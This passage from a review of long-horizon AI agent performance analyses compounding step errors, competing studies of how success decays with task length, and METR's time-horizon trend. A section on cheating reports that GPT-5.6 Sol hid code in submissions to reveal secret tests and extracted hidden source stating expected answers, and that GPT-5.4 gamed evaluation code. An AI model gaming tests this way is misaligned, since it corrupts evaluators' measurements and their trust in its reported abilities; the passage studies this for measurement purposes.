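A model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel rather than in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which probably can't be shortened by working in parallel. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but managed substantially more with it. Spreading a fixed number of steps over more turns had no consistent effect. Qwen3-32B did worse with many tiny turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with medium-sized ones.

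Results are much poorer when the model also has to find the steps. *LongCoT*, by Motwani, Nichols and colleagues, presents 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and a checkable answer, but solving it takes many interdependent steps, each of which a leading model can do in isolation. The best models at the time of release were GPT-5.2, which solved 9.8% of the problems, and Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 6.1%. Small error rates on individual steps could produce scores this low, since an agent with a step accuracy of 97.7% would finish a chain of 100 steps about 9.8% of the time. But a model can also fail by choosing the wrong steps, so these scores reflect both planning and execution.

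### Is the decay geometric?

In the simple model, p^n, success falls geometrically with length. Three studies from 2026 each report a different shape.

Mittal (2026) concludes in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that the decay is geometric. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. In three of these, the model tracks account balances, follows a variable through a series of reassignments, or applies a series of edits to a text. In the fourth, an agent follows a hidden chain of nodes, using a tool that reveals where each node leads. Of the three curve shapes Mittal compared, the geometric one fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

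The geometric curve, p^n, fit best of the three shapes, but other results in the study don't match it. Average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, whereas p^n requires it to stay constant. (If Mittal scored each step against the true state of the task, errors carried over from earlier steps would explain some of the fall.) The tool-using task also produced some sharp drops in success. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded at 2 and 4 steps, but succeeded 87% of the time at 8 and only 13% at 16. A geometric curve through the 8-step result would give about 76% at 16.

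Mittal then uses an average step accuracy of 61% to project success rates of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But with 61%, the formula gives about 2% at 8 steps and almost zero at 100. The published numbers would make sense if Mittal projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. In that case, the 24% comes from a minority of combinations with nearly perfect step accuracy, and hardly any combinations have a step accuracy near 61%.

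*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer. The study ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, grouped by the estimated time a human would need. The mean success rate was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes), 59.8% on medium ones (5 to 30 minutes), 50.5% on long ones (30 minutes to 2 hours) and 52.1% on very long ones (2 hours or more).

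The geometric baseline treats long tasks as four times the length of short ones, so it predicts a success rate of p^4, where p is the success rate on short tasks. Using the mean p of 0.763, it predicts 0.763^4, or 34%, well below the observed 50.5%. The 34% is a little too low, because the average of several fourth powers is higher than the fourth power of the average. The next table applies the baseline to each model separately.

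| Model | Short tasks (%) | Geometric prediction for long tasks (%) | Observed on long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 74.5 | 84.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7 | 29.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
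| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 76.3 | 45.6 | 50.5 |

Only Qwen3 30B is clearly below its prediction. GLM-4.5 Air is about 2 points below, well within its margin of error of nearly 9 points. On medium tasks, which the baseline treats as twice as long as short ones, Mistral Nemo is clearly below its prediction (12% against 29%), and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B are borderline. So the claim holds for a few of the weaker models at particular lengths, but not for the group as a whole or for its strongest members.

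The factor of four is doubtful. Very long tasks take a person at least 24 times as long as any short task. If DeepSeek V3's success rate fell geometrically with human time, it would be at most 17% on the very long tasks, but it was 79.8%. The tasks differ less in the number of steps an agent takes. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks which take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same human length. The average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between short and very long software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

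Khanal and colleagues' long tasks are also different tasks rather than longer versions of the short ones. They argue that errors spread from step to step, and cite as evidence that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing even the first part of a task in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. But a failure in the first part can't come from mistakes in earlier parts. It seems more likely that the very long tasks were harder from the start.

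In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks more alike. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens existing tasks either by inserting steps that no solution can skip or by joining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Success held up fairly well for the first few extensions and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases, while success on the robot tasks fell steeply almost from the beginning.

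These experiments measure length in subtasks, but a subtask can add one action or several. A sudden drop in success as subtasks are added may be more gradual when length is measured in actions. Joining tasks also lowers overall success even if the agent does each task as well as before. If it completes each of five independent tasks 80% of the time, it completes all five 33% of the time. METR wouldn't count such a bundle as a long task.

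The three studies measure length in different units, so they contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. None of them shows that a single curve fits different models and kinds of work.

### What to keep in the context

Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when they kept only the most recent turns in its context, as expected if errors in the context lead to more errors. But in Mittal's experiments, success fell faster as tasks got longer when the model saw a shortened history. When all the instructions came in a single prompt, success started lower but fell at about the same rate as when they came one at a time. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

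That conclusion is too strong, because shortening a history removes information as well as text. In the running sum, the latest total and the dictionary contain everything the model needs, but a model that tracks several account balances may need details that the shortened version leaves out. The harmless turns in ALFWorld also lowered success, so length alone can hurt performance, at least for one small model.

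Removing only failed actions from a run's record may work better than removing the oldest material. When Wang, An and colleagues deleted the two most recent failed actions, the success rate rose by 14 to 20 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from the shorter record, and only runs with at least two failures were eligible. Adding material can hurt performance. Khanal and colleagues tested a scaffold that let agents write notes for themselves and added these notes to every later prompt. On the longer tasks, it lowered the scores of six models, made little difference to four and clearly helped none.

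### Does step accuracy level off?

A ceiling on step accuracy would eventually stop the 50% length from growing, like the floor on errors in the earlier table. Mittal reports that step accuracy rises with model size but "saturates well below 1". The evidence is a correlation of 0.36 between step accuracy and the logarithm of size, among open models with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters. A correlation that weak suggests that size predicts step accuracy poorly, but it doesn't locate a ceiling. Mittal also argues that any accuracy below 1 guarantees eventual failure, which is true if agents can't repair errors. Even then, accuracy could keep improving forever, with failures coming after 20,000 steps instead of 20.

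The models are also weak by current standards. The three proprietary ones were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the largest open one was DeepSeek-V3. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family as Claude 3 Haiku, scores 127. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of the four models in the table of running sums, scores 146. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models quoted for LongCoT, scores 153, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. These scores don't measure how many steps Claude Fable 5 could carry out, but a plateau among models near 127 would be weak evidence that models near 162 plateau too.

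DeepSeek-V3 provides a more direct reason for doubt. Mittal includes it among the models that level off, but in the running-sum experiment it could sum no more than six numbers when answering directly, while its reasoning version summed more than 100. Further training and written reasoning greatly raised that limit.

Mittal's worst collapse came on the task with the tool, so a ban on tools doesn't explain the result. But the tool Mittal describes only inspects one node at a time, and an agent that could run code could follow the whole chain with a short program. Some failures also had little to do with carrying out steps, because in 21% of runs the model gave at least one reply that the scaffold could not parse as a valid action.

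In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants to count repeated letters without tools. Models gave exact answers up to some length and then lost count altogether. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, jumped from correct answers to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Inside Gemma 3 27B, Dai and Fan found a signal that rose steadily with the count and disappeared at the point where the answers went wrong. This failure looks like running out of some internal resource rather than accumulating independent errors. Newer models could often count further, but every model had a limit, and reasoning versions used several times as many tokens for little or no gain.

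This seems to conflict with GPT-5's sum of 2,176 numbers. The reason may be that the words in the running sum differ, so a model can keep its place by copying each one into its reasoning, while identical letters in a row give it nothing to tell one position from another. The counting limit applies to a model working without tools, since an agent that can run code can count the letters with one line.

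The evidence for the claimed ceiling in Mittal's study comes largely from weak models, and the limit on counting depends on the ban on tools. When Khanal and colleagues let agents run commands, the three best models completed about 80% of the very long tasks. None of these experiments combines the three things needed to test for a real ceiling: a leading current model, free use of code, and a single task that gets longer in known steps.

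### When steps differ and errors can be undone

In the running sum, all steps are alike, and a wrong total counts as a failure even if the model later corrects it. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. It may not even be necessary for agents with a calculator. The mechanism that carries over best from the experiment is that an error can make the next one more likely. The number of steps a model can sum is much weaker evidence of how long it could work on, say, a database.

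Wang, Bai and colleagues used a language model to sort the failed runs in HORIZON by cause. Its labels agreed well with a human judge's on a sample of 40. They attribute 72.5% of the failures to problems during the run, such as bad plans, misread instructions and building on earlier mistakes. The other 27.5% involved forgotten constraints, limited memory and false assumptions. In one example, an agent leaves deleted records in an early database table and then bases all its later figures on that table. Clearing the agent's context would not fix this, because the error is in the database, but the agent could find the error by checking the table and then rebuild it.

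Whether such an error ruins the run depends partly on the scaffold. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scaffold that saves the agent's context and working environment together at regular checkpoints. After a mistake, the agent can return both to an earlier state and try again with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks with several models and scaffolds. An experiment that doesn't let the agent undo anything would not measure this gain.

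The survey *The Horizon Gap* treats independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and describes results that depart from this baseline. In Vending-Bench, for example, agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context window was. Self-conditioning could explain why only some runs break down, since earlier errors make later ones more likely. The survey found no theory that reliably predicts which runs will do so.

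## The trend in the length of tasks agents can finish

The main evidence on how fast agents improve is METR's record of time horizons, which runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of late 2026. Experiments like the running sum can't measure this well because they compare only a few models at one moment. In METR's record, time horizons grow exponentially, and the growth has been faster since about 2023. The growth rate stays about the same under most changes to the analysis. The horizon of a single model is much less certain and can shift by a factor of two or more, especially for the newest models.

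### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours.

METR then pays skilled contractors to do the same tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

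METR then tests the agents by putting each model in a scaffold and running it six times on every task, up to a limit on time and tokens. (The original work used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

For each agent, METR fits the logistic curve described earlier, choosing the horizon and slope that best match the agent's successes and failures. To avoid overcounting similar tasks, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so ten related tasks together count about as much as three unrelated ones. The fitted curve gives both the 50% and the 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.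 To get confidence intervals, METR repeats the calculation many times on random draws of task families, tasks and runs.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, with horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

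### From seven months to about four

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly 11 doublings in six years. An exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

Growth in task length seemed to be speeding up, but the evidence came from few models. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He described this as somewhat faster progress than before, without any very large jumps.

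In January 2026 METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR remeasured 14 models and compared the trends (95% intervals in brackets, where METR gives them).

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
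| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new suite's first row uses the old estimates for the three oldest models. The lower rows show faster growth because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. OpenAI released these models 29 months apart. On the old tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's, a doubling every 6.2 months. On the new tasks, it was 61 times as long, a doubling every 4.9 months.

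Neither model had changed between the two measurements. METR also switched to different evaluation software, but found that this had only a small effect. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Zhao points out that the suites share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications. An entirely new set of tasks could change the doubling time further.

### Running out of long tasks

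In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months before it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, but she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

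Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the data that were longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left only five for finding the limits of its ability.

A rough calculation shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose the suite's 31 long tasks each take 12 hours and success follows a logistic curve with the slope derived earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 (β = 0.6).

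| True 50% horizon | Long tasks solved, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 17 |
| 64 hours | 23 |
| 256 hours | 27 |
| 512 hours | 28 |

Chance alone would move these counts by about two tasks in either direction, because an agent usually succeeds in all its runs on a task or in none. The suite could probably distinguish a 16-hour agent from a 256-hour one, but hardly a 64-hour agent from a 256-hour one. Going from 256 to 512 hours adds about one task to the count, the same effect as a single task with a broken scoring program.

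The lengths of these tasks are uncertain too. METR has human timings for only 5 of the 31, and the rest are estimates. This is likely in part because the original study counted people who hadn't finished after eight hours as failures.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, reports that METR leaves out any model above that limit when it fits the trend, and the study follows the same rule. The rule is sensible, but it makes recent growth look a little slower than it was, because when two equally good models are near the limit, the one with a lucky result is left out and the unlucky one stays in.

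### When the score depends on cheating

In June 2026, the scoring of a few runs affected METR's measurement more than everything else did. METR (2026) began evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

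METR's report confirms that the horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and treats these attempts. R&D World gives METR's three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. On the assumptions of the rough calculation above, an 11-hour horizon corresponds to solving 15 of the 31 long tasks and a 270-hour horizon to solving 27, so the results on 12 tasks could account for the whole range.

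The normal rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably understates what the model can do, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success is worse, because reading the answer shows no ability to do the work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the normal rule.

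The problem existed on a smaller scale before GPT-5.6 Sol. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours under the normal rule and 13 hours when exploits counted. The ratio is 2.3, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and METR believes that the prompts in its own scaffold can influence how often a model cheats.

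### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a larger collection of tasks. Besides the much longer tasks mentioned earlier, it includes some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

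Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, with a range of about 5 to 50 times across the interval. The interval excludes the original seven-month doubling time but includes both of the faster ones from January, 89 days (2.9 months) and 131 days (4.3 months), so we can't tell from it whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026.

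If the trend continues, the 50% horizon will reach 200 hours in July 2027. Going from a 40-hour week to 200 hours takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at 3.6 months per doubling. METR's extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the growth rate stays the same and that 200-hour tasks resemble shorter ones.

Task length doesn't seem to be the only thing that affects whether models succeed. Among tasks of equal length, the models did worse on the costlier ones, so a suite with more of these tasks would give shorter horizons for the same models.

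Models also did worse than human experts on tasks without clear, fast feedback. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that much of the progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which works well when a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

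METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR based the comparison mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. As time horizons become harder to measure, such judgments may have to rely more on a few demanding tasks and on what developers disclose.

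The next table lists the horizons of the main models. The figure for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from Aigazine. The rows from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 use the January suite, which is why GPT-5's horizon is longer than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR first reported. These rows, and probably the GPT-5.3-Codex row, predate the March 2026 correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval or caveat |
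|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | about 6.5 hours | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours if exploits count |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | not a robust measurement |
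| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | includes the longer tasks of November 2026 |

Most neighbouring intervals overlap, so it is often uncertain which of two models released a few months apart can finish longer tasks, but the overall increase from minutes to hours is clear.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's length as exact, although it is often based on a few people's times or on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the analysis, which widened the confidence intervals of the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

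The two findings are compatible because an error can change every horizon without changing the doubling time. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. On a logarithmic scale, this would move the whole trend line up without changing its slope. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the doubling time.

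Some errors probably do differ in this way. METR expected noise in the task lengths to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models, which are near the upper end of the suite. Using one method, METR estimated that these horizons should be about 30% lower, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction would change the trend only slightly. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, horizons doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.6 months. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 30% shorter, they doubled 7.2 times, or once every 4.9 months.

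Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect. When half the people who try a task give up, the average time of those who finish understates the task's difficulty. Including the failures raised ErnestScribbler's horizon estimates by 28% to 47%.

ErnestScribbler found one possible bias but can't test for it with the public data. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. If the people timed on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the shortest, the true number of doublings in the example would be 8.7 instead of 7.7 and the doubling time would be 4.0 months, so growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

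Another criticism is that too few tasks lie near the length where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at only 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) attributes this to the model failing every task between two and four hours long, which pulled the whole fitted curve down. This is a fair criticism of the fit, but METR's estimate for the same model barely changed, to 60 minutes, on the revised suite with 73 new tasks.

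The 80% horizons are less certain, partly because "80% success" has two meanings. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a task picked at random. The second horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. Moss estimated the horizon of the newest model at the time, probably Claude Opus 4.5, at about 110 minutes under the first definition and about 5 minutes under the second. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

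### Whether equal multiples are equally hard

Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Over most of the remaining range, difficulty rose steadily with human time.

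The flat stretch most affects six models with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly identical for the strongest models, so the objection changes the middle of METR's chart far more than its recent end.

Their analysis also addresses the objection by giving each AI system a single ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The straight line on METR's chart is therefore evidence of steady improvement on these tasks, even if "time horizon" is a misleading name for some of the points on it.

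The longest task in the data was 30 hours, so nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond that. If week-long tasks are about as hard as day-long ones, a modest improvement in models would make horizons jump. If they are much harder, horizons would stall even while models kept improving. Either could happen without any change in the pace of research.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale. To say that capability is growing exponentially or levelling off, one needs a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and no benchmark provides one. This is a good reason not to treat METR's chart as a measurement of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that agents can finish longer tasks, because an hour of human work has a meaning of its own. Someone who wants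 to delegate a week's work needs to know whether an agent can do it, and answering that doesn't require a unit of capability.

### How realistic the tasks are

METR's chart has been influential well beyond research. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, and many people share it as evidence that AI will soon replace a large part of the workforce. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to this use of the chart, mainly because he considers the tasks unrealistic.

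METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, because they are well specified and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can check. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. Code can also pass automatic tests and still be too badly written to use, and in METR's later work agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of relying on such tests.

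METR's best reply is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied the method to benchmarks for other kinds of work and also found exponential trends, although the horizons were often much longer or shorter. This reply covers only areas where the time a task takes people predicts how difficult it is for models. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, the odds of failure rose by less than 28% with each doubling of task length. The relationship was weak for video understanding, for example. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and others that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

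So Witkin's criticism is mainly a reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an employee's work. It would also cast doubt on the trend if agents were improving more slowly on messy work than on clean tasks. The weak results on judgment in the November update suggest they might be, but those results compare models with people at a single point in time, so they don't measure improvement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses records from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are much shorter and, at OpenAI, have grown more slowly.

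### The shape of the curve

In METR's measurements, the length of tasks agents can finish has grown clearly faster since 2023 than the original pace of doubling every seven months, and the November interval rules out a return to that pace. The data aren't enough to tell whether the faster growth is a second, steeper exponential or part of a continuing acceleration.

If growth in task length keeps accelerating, the doubling time should keep shrinking. The January suite gave a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for those since 2024, which looks like acceleration. The November estimate of 3.6 months doesn't continue that pattern, though its uncertainty interval is wide enough to allow it. Reinforcement learning, which AI companies expanded rapidly from a small base, may have caused the speed-up. If so, growth in task length might slow once this training takes up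 a large share of their computing budget and they can no longer expand it as quickly.

Nor is there a measured slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had one of about 40 hours at most nine months later. These two points imply a doubling about every five months, which could suggest a slowdown, but the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to establish one. If its true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was about three months, and if it was 66 hours, there was no growth.

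The general problem, as stated in Moss's title, is that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories. Curves that pass through the same points can diverge widely afterward. The next table shows three trajectories that start at 40 hours and first double in 3.6 months. Each later doubling takes 10% longer than the one before it in the first column, the same time in the second, and 10% less time in the third.

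| Time from now | Slowing growth | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 122 hours | 127 hours | 134 hours |
| 1 year | 320 hours | 400 hours | 580 hours |
| 2 years | 1,600 hours | 4,100 hours | 56,000 hours |

No benchmark could distinguish these curves after six months. After two years they differ by a factor of more than 30, but only a suite with tasks of the right length would show it. On any of the three curves, an agent would soon solve nearly every task in a suite that stops at 30 hours. Its score would then level off because of the suite's limit, whether progress was slowing down or accelerating.

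METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because it has seen no evidence of slowing. It adds that fitting such a curve to early data is unreliable, since small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings. This unreliability is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule out the existence of one.

Longer tasks would help measure longer horizons, but they quickly become impractical. METR's tasks take up to 30 hours, and it trusts its results only for horizons up to 16 hours. If the same ratio holds, measuring a 400-hour horizon would require tasks of about 750 hours. Timing one person on one such task would take more than four months of full-time work.

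## How these gains differ from gains on single-turn benchmarks

A percentage score can't go above 100%, so progress on any fixed set of questions must eventually flatten, while a measured time horizon can keep growing until agents can complete the longest tasks in the test. Much of the contrast between flat test scores and exponentially growing horizons comes from this difference between the two measures.

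### Ceilings

MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions on subjects from genetics to international law, is a typical single-turn benchmark. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and AI companies no longer report their MMLU scores. Meanwhile, the longest time horizon rose from about 40 minutes (OpenAI's o1, in December 2024) to 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6).

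METR also runs out of sufficiently hard tasks, but its time-horizon estimates then keep rising and become less certain instead of levelling off. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an early estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

The time horizon also rises with an ordinary percentage score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Lewis plotted this share for each model and found that every 6 percentage points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon. METR estimated in January that the horizon has doubled every 4.3 months for models since 2023, which is equivalent to a gain of about 17 points a year. At 6 points per doubling, only about 17 doublings separate a score of zero from a perfect score.

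### What a point is worth

The next table shows a hypothetical series of models, each of which makes half as many errors on single questions as the one before. The third column gives the score on a test like MMLU, assuming the models get no credit for faulty questions. The last column uses the formula for independent errors.

| Model | True accuracy on single questions | Score with 6.5% faulty questions | Steps at 50% success |
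|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 91.6% | 34 |
| B | 99% | 92.6% | 69 |
| C | 99.5% | 93.0% | 138 |
| D | 99.75% | 93.3% | 277 |
| E | 99.875% | 93.4% | 554 |

Each model scores at most one point higher than its predecessor on the single-turn benchmark, but finishes tasks twice as long. From model B to model E, the measured score rises by 0.8 points, which is about how much chance alone moves a score on a test of 1,000 questions, while the length of the tasks the models finish grows eightfold.

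This holds only if the benchmark questions resemble the steps of the task, so that accuracy is the same on both. The running-sum experiment met that condition because every step was the same small question, but most real work doesn't. Answering a question about international law, for example, has little in common with deciding which file to open. The table therefore shows how a flat score could hide a large gain in task length, but we can't use it to predict from an MMLU score how long a task an agent can complete.

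### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way round the ceilings is to combine many tests into a single scale. The capability scores quoted earlier come from such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark, which Lewis writes as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If α is 1, one unit of capability takes a model from 27% to 50%, or from 88% to 95%, or from 98.2% to 99.3%. The same improvement shows up as 23 points, 7 points or 1 point, depending on how full the test already is.

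The index has no maximum score. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and in September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Later scores were above that trend. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2. The gain from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 was about 19 points a year, so models scoring near the maximum on question tests in this period is not evidence of a general slowdown.

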